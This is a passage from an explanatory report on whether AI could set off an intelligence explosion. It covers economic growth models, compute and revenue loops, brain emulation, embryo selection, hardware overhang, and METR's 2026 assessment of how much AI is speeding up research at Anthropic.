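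Revenue has grown about that fast. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The figures are unaudited. At these rates, revenue would have passed seven times its level at the start of 2025 by the spring of 2026.

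The calculation does not show that the condition has been met. It credits all the growth to better models, although some came from customers who were slow to adopt AI and from new chips that let companies serve more people. The recent rise in the growth rate also comes largely from one company. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the average has risen as Anthropic's share has grown. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd thinks Anthropic's growth may fall towards OpenAI's now that it has caught up.

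Spending has grown more slowly than revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies' compute grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. The price of compute has historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, so their spending on compute would have grown roughly 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year. That leaves room for more investment out of revenue, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect AI to earn. Outside investment can therefore make the loop faster than revenue alone would allow, but the loop can also stop if investors lose confidence.

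80,000 Hours puts investment in chip production at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to reach trillions if a chip that costs about $2 an hour can do a knowledge worker's job. But that money buys less compute when prices rise. In early 2026, Todd found that compute prices had risen by 30 per cent in four months, the first sharp increase, so the same budget bought 23 per cent less compute. Higher prices also make building data centres more profitable, but new chip factories take years to build.

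The loop through the whole economy has barely started. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. AI companies can grow only for a while by taking a larger share of existing spending. An industry that starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year would equal all of that output after five years, so by then it must either have made the economy much larger or have slowed down.

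### What economists' models predict

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones work out what automation could do to an entire economy. They distinguish accelerating growth that stays finite from a finite-time singularity.

Suppose first that machines produce all goods, including more machines. Ignoring wear, the growth rate is then

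rate of technological progress + share of output invested × output per machine.

If progress raises output per machine by 2 per cent a year, a fifth of output is invested, and each machine at first produces a quarter of its own value a year, the economy grows by 7 per cent a year. Output per machine doubles in about 35 years, which raises growth to 12 per cent, and after another 35 years growth reaches 22 per cent. The growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite.

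In a second case, people still produce the goods, but machines do all the research. The economy can then reach a singularity, as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. The shortcut for two technologies, applied to ideas and machines, gives the exact condition. Ideas have a gap of β, the rate at which they get harder to find in the Jones equation. Machines have a gap of 1, because they do not help to produce more machines. Both links have an elasticity of 1, so the economy accelerates only if β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is well below 1 for semiconductors but well above it for the American economy as a whole, so automating research alone would not be enough to make the whole economy accelerate.

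If machines both do the research and produce the goods, the gap for machines falls to zero. The product of the two gaps is then also zero, so the economy accelerates no matter how hard ideas are to find. A review of the economic literature by Trammell and Korinek reaches the compatible conclusion that automating all production would sharply raise growth even if no research were automated, while automating research alone might not.

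Partial automation speeds up growth much less. Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the tasks people still do limit how much automating the others can raise output. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can settle into steady exponential growth. In one simulation, workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as the share of tasks left to them approaches zero, because those tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap.

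*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links this kind of economy to the growth of compute. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more inference compute supplies more digital workers for each task. The economy invests part of the extra output in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software, which starts the next round. The model includes extra costs for expanding quickly and limits such as the energy supply.

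80,000 Hours uses *GATE* as its example of a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The model assumes that a planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest, and that the supply of data never limits AI. Both assumptions probably make its dates too early. Instead of the planner, users can simulate investors who are unsure how much compute automation will take, which would tend to reduce investment. The model also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, which probably makes its dates too late.

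### Tasks that machines still cannot do

The main objection from economists is that a few unautomated tasks can cancel most of the benefit of automating the others. If a task accounts for 2 per cent of all costs and nothing can replace it, making it free saves only about 2 per cent. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines can do the automated tasks in unlimited amounts, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Output can then reach at most 1.2 times its original level when machines do 10 per cent of the tasks, 4 times when they do half, and 100 times when they do 90 per cent. The large gains come late, so for a long time better AI would add little to the money available for more compute.

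Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain and argues that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of its weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured how past automation contributed to American growth and used the results to project future growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes two of their projections, that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Their paper is preliminary, and other assumptions give much faster growth. In its fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor (2026) in *weak links and limits to economic growth*. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will come sooner.

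Much of this disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that economic models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Even given such automation, it puts the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, because the prediction extends the models far beyond the conditions they have been tested in.

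An intelligence explosion also needs much less automation than an economic explosion. A loop through software, chips and AI revenue could accelerate even if haircuts and court cases took as long as they do now. Only weak links in AI research, chipmaking and the work that customers pay AI to do would hold it back.

### Slow links and missing measurements

The dominant eigenvalue shows whether a system will eventually accelerate, but not when. Suppose B in the earlier example responds a tenth as fast, as chip factories might compared with software. The elasticities are unchanged and the eigenvalue is still 1.1, but A now takes 19 years instead of 7.5 to improve a thousandfold. A's growth rate falls to less than half its starting value over the first ten years before rising. Forecasters watching A during that decade would probably conclude that no explosion was coming.

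The slow link matters less if software progress can accelerate without waiting for hardware. Investors can also shorten the delay by paying for factories before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues still expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, which is one reason they have focused on measuring software first.

Measuring the full system is much harder because the three-part condition adds five elasticities, and only the effect of training compute on capability has a reasonably good estimate. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research, and very little on how much they spend on data. Small errors in the estimates could reverse the conclusion about acceleration. If the two links in the first example were 0.35 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue would be 0.95, and progress in both technologies would slow down.

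Even without precise measurements, we know that adding a helpful link to a system can never lower its dominant eigenvalue. An estimate that counts only software is therefore a lower bound on the strength of the whole system, as long as the added links help and leave the existing ones unchanged. But some links do harm. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so a company that sells more AI may have less compute left for experiments. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up its growth of early 2026 because there was not enough compute to serve that many customers.

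## Brain emulation, human enhancement and the order in which technologies arrive

Before language models, people who tried to predict when an intelligence explosion would occur considered developments well outside the AI industry. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, listed some that could bring human-level AI sooner.

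| Accelerator | Their reasoning |
|---|---|
| More hardware | Researchers can use brute force where they lack a clever method |
| Better algorithms | An insight can do the work of many chips. The chess program Deep Junior played at world-champion level in 2003 with about a hundredth of the computing speed that Deep Blue used in 1997 |
| Larger datasets | Speech recognition and machine translation had improved greatly once researchers had much more data |
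| Psychology and neuroscience | The brain is a working example of intelligence, and AI had already borrowed neural networks and reinforcement learning from the study of brains and behaviour |
| Faster science | More countries were producing research, and scientists had better tools and might one day enhance their own thinking |
| Incentives | Companies profit from replacing workers with machines, and both companies and governments want to be first |

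They also listed four obstacles. Moore's law could end, ideas in AI could get harder to find, a disaster could halt research, and people could decide not to build AI or stop others from building it. Researchers have since measured the slowdown in chip progress and the falling supply of ideas, but disasters and political decisions are still very hard to include in a forecast.

Hardware, algorithms, data and incentives are now part of feedback loops involving AI companies and their suppliers. More radical forms of neuroscience and faster science include copying a human brain into software and selecting embryos for higher intelligence. Either could in principle supply extra researchers without any advance in AI.

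### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. It is appealing as a route to machine intelligence because nobody would have to understand how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which they change could be enough. A company could then copy an emulated scientist as easily as any other software.

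A brain emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention.

Emulation has three requirements:

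- **Scanning.** Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice finely enough to see the synapses, the connections between neurons.
- **Translation.** Software traces each neuron through the images, finds its synapses and estimates how each part behaves. This also requires good mathematical models of neurons.
- **Computing power.** A computer has to store the model and run it, along with a much less demanding simulation of a body and its surroundings.

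The technologies needed for brain emulation advance at different rates because different people pay for them. Computers have a mass market, while microscopes and image processing depend on research budgets and a few specialised uses. Hardly anyone outside the field needs to process a whole brain's tissue or work out from an image what a synapse does, so Sandberg and Bostrom considered progress on these problems the hardest to forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

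Brain emulation becomes possible only when the last of its three requirements is met. If each has an even chance of being ready by 2045, independently of the others, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulated when the requirements would be met, including a budget large enough to buy the computers. It found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all.

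The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends greatly on how much of its detail must be reproduced. The 2008 roadmap calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time, using a slow trend for ordinary computers and a fast one for supercomputers.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Slow trend | Fast trend |
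|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, synapses and the timing of signals | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Also the electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought one of these three levels would be enough. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle level was enough, and they expected computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the main constraints.

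### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

The main constraint on brain emulation turned out to be the data needed to translate a brain scan into a working model. A single graphics chip can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but nobody has faithfully emulated even the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists mapped in 1986. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers would need to record the neurons' activity to learn this, and the best recordings of the worm capture only about half of its neurons at once.

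Scanning has improved much faster. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but the largest detailed reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 per cent of its brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, considers emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons (a human brain has about 86 billion) plausible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

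AI is helping brain emulation more than emulation is helping AI. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has since brought the cost of corrections down to about the cost of imaging. AI cannot remove the physical work of imaging so easily. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, calculates that imaging a human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A cheaper method that swells the tissue and images it with ordinary light might take 16,000, but nobody has yet combined the necessary parts.

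The memo also estimates how soon emulation could follow if superintelligent AI already existed. Neurons grown for experiments take months to mature, tissue takes weeks to prepare, and researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The author puts the total at six months if everything works the first time, but thinks more than a year is more realistic.

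Even then there would be few emulations. A synapse's state has to stay in memory even when the synapse is inactive, so the memo estimates that one emulation running in real time would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips that one forecast expects to exist by the end of 2027 could run only 5,000 emulated people. The author developed these estimates with Claude's help, and they rest on uncertain assumptions about how far the model can be simplified. But if the true chip requirement were a tenth of the estimate, the same supply would still run only 50,000.

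Emulation research could also speed up AI less directly, by revealing how the brain learns. The memo estimates that this effect would be tiny, and that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

### Selecting embryos

Fertility clinics often produce several embryos for one couple. If a genetic test could predict each embryo's later intelligence, the parents could implant the one with the highest score. The expected gain is

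spread of predicted scores among siblings × expected lead of the best embryo,

where the lead is in standard deviations. It grows slowly with the number of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated gains that correspond to a spread of about 7.5 IQ points. A later cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, finds that common genetic variants can explain at least a third of the differences in measured intelligence. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and siblings show half of the genetic variance in the population, so a third gives a spread of

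15 × √0.33 ÷ √2 ≈ 6.1 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected lead of the best | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with a spread of 6.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

These gains would require a test that captures all of the assumed genetic influence, which real tests do not. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only six or seven points, and a normal round of fertility treatment doesn't produce 100 embryos.

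A small gain in average IQ can produce many more exceptional people. If selection from ten embryos raised the average by 11.5 points and left the spread unchanged, about 1.3 per cent of the selected children would score above 145, compared with 0.13 per cent of other children. But if only 1 per cent of parents used selection, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 8 per cent. By comparison, AI companies have recently more than doubled their research staff each year by hiring.

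The children also have to grow up, so an embryo selected in 2026 would not be a 25-year-old until about 2052. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger ones accumulating over several generations. They also discussed making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which might let a laboratory repeat the selection several times without waiting for anyone to be born between rounds. That could make the gains much larger, but children born from the final embryos would still need more than two decades to become researchers.

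### Spare hardware when the software arrives

The order in which technologies arrive can also affect how fast an intelligence explosion runs. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a popular argument that human-level AI should arrive before 2060. According to this argument, computers as powerful as the human brain will become cheap within decades, and researchers will then find the software for human-level AI within about two more decades.

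The weak step in the argument is from hardware to software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk, notes that hardware had increased a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but AI had not become anywhere near proportionately more intelligent. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

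If software is the constraint, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find those ideas, they already have a hardware overhang, meaning enough computing power to run many copies of the new AI. Salamon (2011) adds that the spare hardware could instead make each AI think much faster than a person.

Suppose a company's compute doubles every year, and in year 0 it has enough to run exactly one human-level AI but lacks the software. If the software arrives five years later, the company can start with 2^5 = 32 copies.

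| Year in which the software arrives | Copies on the first day | Copies in year 10 | Time from the first copy to 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 years |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | None |

A forecaster who pushes back the date of human-level AI should expect a faster explosion afterwards, but not an earlier superintelligence. If the software arrives in year 0, the AI can spend the first five years improving itself and its chips, so it should be further ahead by year 10 than if the software had arrived later.

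Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and gradual. It could happen if researchers succeed only by building ever larger models, in which case the AI would arrive late and still need most of the available hardware. It could also happen if research depends heavily on experiments. Before the AI arrived, human researchers would have been using the chips in the example to run experiments. If thought is a poor substitute for experiments, adding copies of the AI would soon stop helping unless the company also got more chips.

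Leading companies now train models about as large as they can afford, which leaves little of the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described. But training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 100 days. Producing a token takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so the same chips could produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. A copy writing ten tokens a second continuously would produce 86 million in that time, so the chips could in principle run about 500,000 copies. The real number would be much lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train and difficult tasks need more computation. Even a hundredth of that number would be 5,000 copies working full time, so the first model able to do all of an AI researcher's job could provide a very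 large research workforce from the start.

The older kind of overhang could return if companies or governments stopped the training of better models while factories kept making chips. With AI compute growing 3.3-fold a year, about 11 times as much would be available after a two-year halt for whatever came next. Companies might buy fewer chips during a long halt, which would shrink the overhang.

### If AI progress stalls

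Embryo selection cannot affect a forecast for the 2030s, and human brain emulation is very unlikely to. They could matter if AI progress stalled for 20 years or more, because researchers selected as embryos would start work in the 2050s, and Sandberg's simulations suggest that emulation might arrive around the same time.

Emulation could arrive suddenly if the translation step is the last one solved, as the case of the worm, with its 302 neurons, suggests it will be. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that computers and scanners powerful enough for larger brains could already exist by then, so researchers might move quickly from simple animals to people. This would be a hardware overhang like the one for AI. If computing power were the last requirement to be met instead, people would see emulated insects, then mice, then monkeys, as computers became large enough for each.

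A long stall in AI would probably delay emulation too. Emulation needs AI to trace neurons through brain images, and the chips to run it would be cheaper if AI companies kept paying for better ones. Embryo selection depends less on AI, but it would take a generation to produce any extra researchers.

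## How much AI speeds up AI research today

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

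### Twice the earlier pace

METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and took no payment. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and let them interview about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

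The main public evidence is the AECI score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Press reports quote different ranges around this result because METR gave several, which measure different things.

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's judgement of Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised by a figure near either end |
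| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95 per cent interval for the benchmark estimate of 1.9, which allows only for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The benchmark estimates that METR gets from other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

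The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One possible reason is that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models understated what they could do. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

Much of the case for a lasting increase in the rate of progress comes from models that the public has never used. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 10 extra points. At the end of that year the score is 20 points higher, just as if the company had doubled its pace. Another year of data would separate the two, because the score would then rise by 10 points after a single jump and by 20 after a lasting change. Anthropic's unreleased models supply some of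 this later data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but that the newer internal models are not.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. That figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

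If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, it accounts for a smaller share of total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would therefore make progress about 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives a boost of about 1.2 times with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, and about 2.1 times with its high figure of 3.

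Most of the help still comes from AI that assists people. In Brinsa's account, a researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. Staff also reported early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

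METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against the argument that extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips, because Anthropic was still adding chips and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

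### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from testing the 80 per cent figure or the finding about bottlenecks.

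There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it did not set out to confirm the finding. METR also says it could be too cautious, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and AECI has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

The finding covers only Anthropic, and only tasks whose answers a computer or a grader can check. OpenAI or Google could be accelerating more or less than Anthropic. Even at Anthropic, nobody has shown that the models' judgement about what to research has improved as fast as their scores on these tasks.

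### From a faster worker to a faster laboratory

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The employees put little effort into their answers, which they gave as emoji reactions, and METR treats them as very weak evidence.

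Even if the answers are accurate, the pace may only have doubled. Speeding up one task raises a worker's overall productivity by less, and speeds up the development of a finished model by less still. Suppose a researcher spends half her time programming and AI makes that half 12 times as fast. Work that used to take her 10 hours now takes 5 hours and 25 minutes, so she is only about 1.8 times as productive overall. If AI did the programming instantly, she would still be only twice as productive.

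Suppose every employee really is 12 times as productive in their whole job, but still shares the same chips for experiments. The standard formula for combining labour with compute then gives the following increases in research output, depending on how easily labour can replace compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour and compute have equal weight | Compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
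| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.83 | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

Part of a company's progress also comes from training with more chips rather than from research, and METR found that this part had not sped up. If added chips supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, research would have to run three times as fast to double the overall pace, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. A twelvefold gain per worker, a threefold gain in research speed and a doubled overall pace could therefore all be true. But many other combinations would also double the pace, so the fact that these figures are compatible is no reason to believe the twelvefold one.

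Other evidence suggests that it is much too high. After Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter definition of such gains. Under this definition, AI provides a fourfold gain if the company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for employees who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a gain that large very unlikely. Shortly before Anthropic announced the model, *My picture of the present in AI* put the comparable gain for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

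People can also misjudge their gains without exaggerating. An engineer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She could honestly report a tenfold speed-up, even though she would never have spent ten hours on the chart and it was worth perhaps two hours of her time. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work in its survey of technical workers. It still regards surveys as flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

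### Eight times as much code

Computer records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in the years before AI wrote much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

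Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold rise in the amount of code still implies a large gain. If programming took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job could not be shortened or skipped, even instant programming would only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that researchers must have replaced some of their other work with code, for example by running ten quick tests instead of spending a day choosing one. In every economic model Kwa (2026) tried, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

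The argument holds only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI can write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people tend to test weaker ideas when code is easy to produce. One reply to Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong suggests that a company might try many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. In that case, the amount of code would rise much faster than useful output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and METR's estimate for the whole company does not depend on it.

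### The companies' own measures

Anthropic has published several other measures of how much its models contribute. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited its June figures, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80 per cent in May 2026 |
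| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | About 26 per cent in late 2025 | 76 per cent in May 2026 |
| Speed-up when a model optimises a piece of training code | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent in February 2026 | 26 per cent in August 2026 |

The 52-fold figure is the most dramatic but probably the least informative about Anthropic's pace. It comes from a test in which the model can measure the effect of every change by running the code, and AI helps most with this kind of task. The code Anthropic uses for its largest training runs cannot have had nearly as much waste to remove.

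The share of work that Claude leads, 26 per cent, comes closer to measuring automation, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervise what Claude leads. Claude might lead many small projects while people make the few decisions that matter most, and it also helps with much of the work that people lead. The figure therefore does not show that the company could dismiss a quarter of its researchers, or that its research is a quarter faster.

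Anthropic also estimates its own acceleration in its system cards, the technical documents it releases with new models. It reported at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. All three figures measure the rise in the pace of progress from every cause.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a gain above two plausible.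 METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically significant, but it matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR had criticised an earlier report in May, objecting that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it (METR, 2026). McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its pace.

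OpenAI has published less that outsiders could use to calculate a speedup. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in. Such agents can save a company a great deal of labour, but they cannot yet run research without people.

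### Time horizons

METR's time horizon lets researchers compare models over a longer period than any company's internal figures do. METR gives an AI tasks that skilled people have also done, or whose length experts have estimated, and records how often it succeeds. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the original version combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps a person can do in a few seconds up to eight-hour research problems. AI usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the AI succeeding half the time.

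The horizon has grown from seconds to hours in a few years, in the rounded figures that Understanding AI gives.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and about every 3.4 months from o1 onwards. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. *METR Time Horizons* finds about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates by others are closer to four months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

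Time horizons can grow faster for reasons other than AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, including the time horizon and the ECI. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People invented this method, so the acceleration did not require AI systems to do research. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in late 2024, within METR's baseline period for Anthropic, so the doubled pace at Anthropic is in addition to at least part of that earlier acceleration.

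The longest horizons are unreliable because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. If an AI completes nearly every task, the length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most of the tasks, and a few lucky successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of the range was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed largely to a lack of data. The times people need for the longest tasks are also mostly guessed rather than measured. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it regards any value above that as unreliable with its current tasks.

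A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, less than a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent. A company can use an AI that fails half the time if the failures are quick to spot, as they are when the task is to make code run faster. But if a researcher needs two days to discover that the result of an eight-hour task is wrong, the AI may save her no time.

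### Research without a set answer

METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and a way to grade the result. Research often has neither. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on this kind of research, using questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting studies. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

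Two studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. But the result fits the other signs that AI is better at carrying out a research plan than at choosing one.

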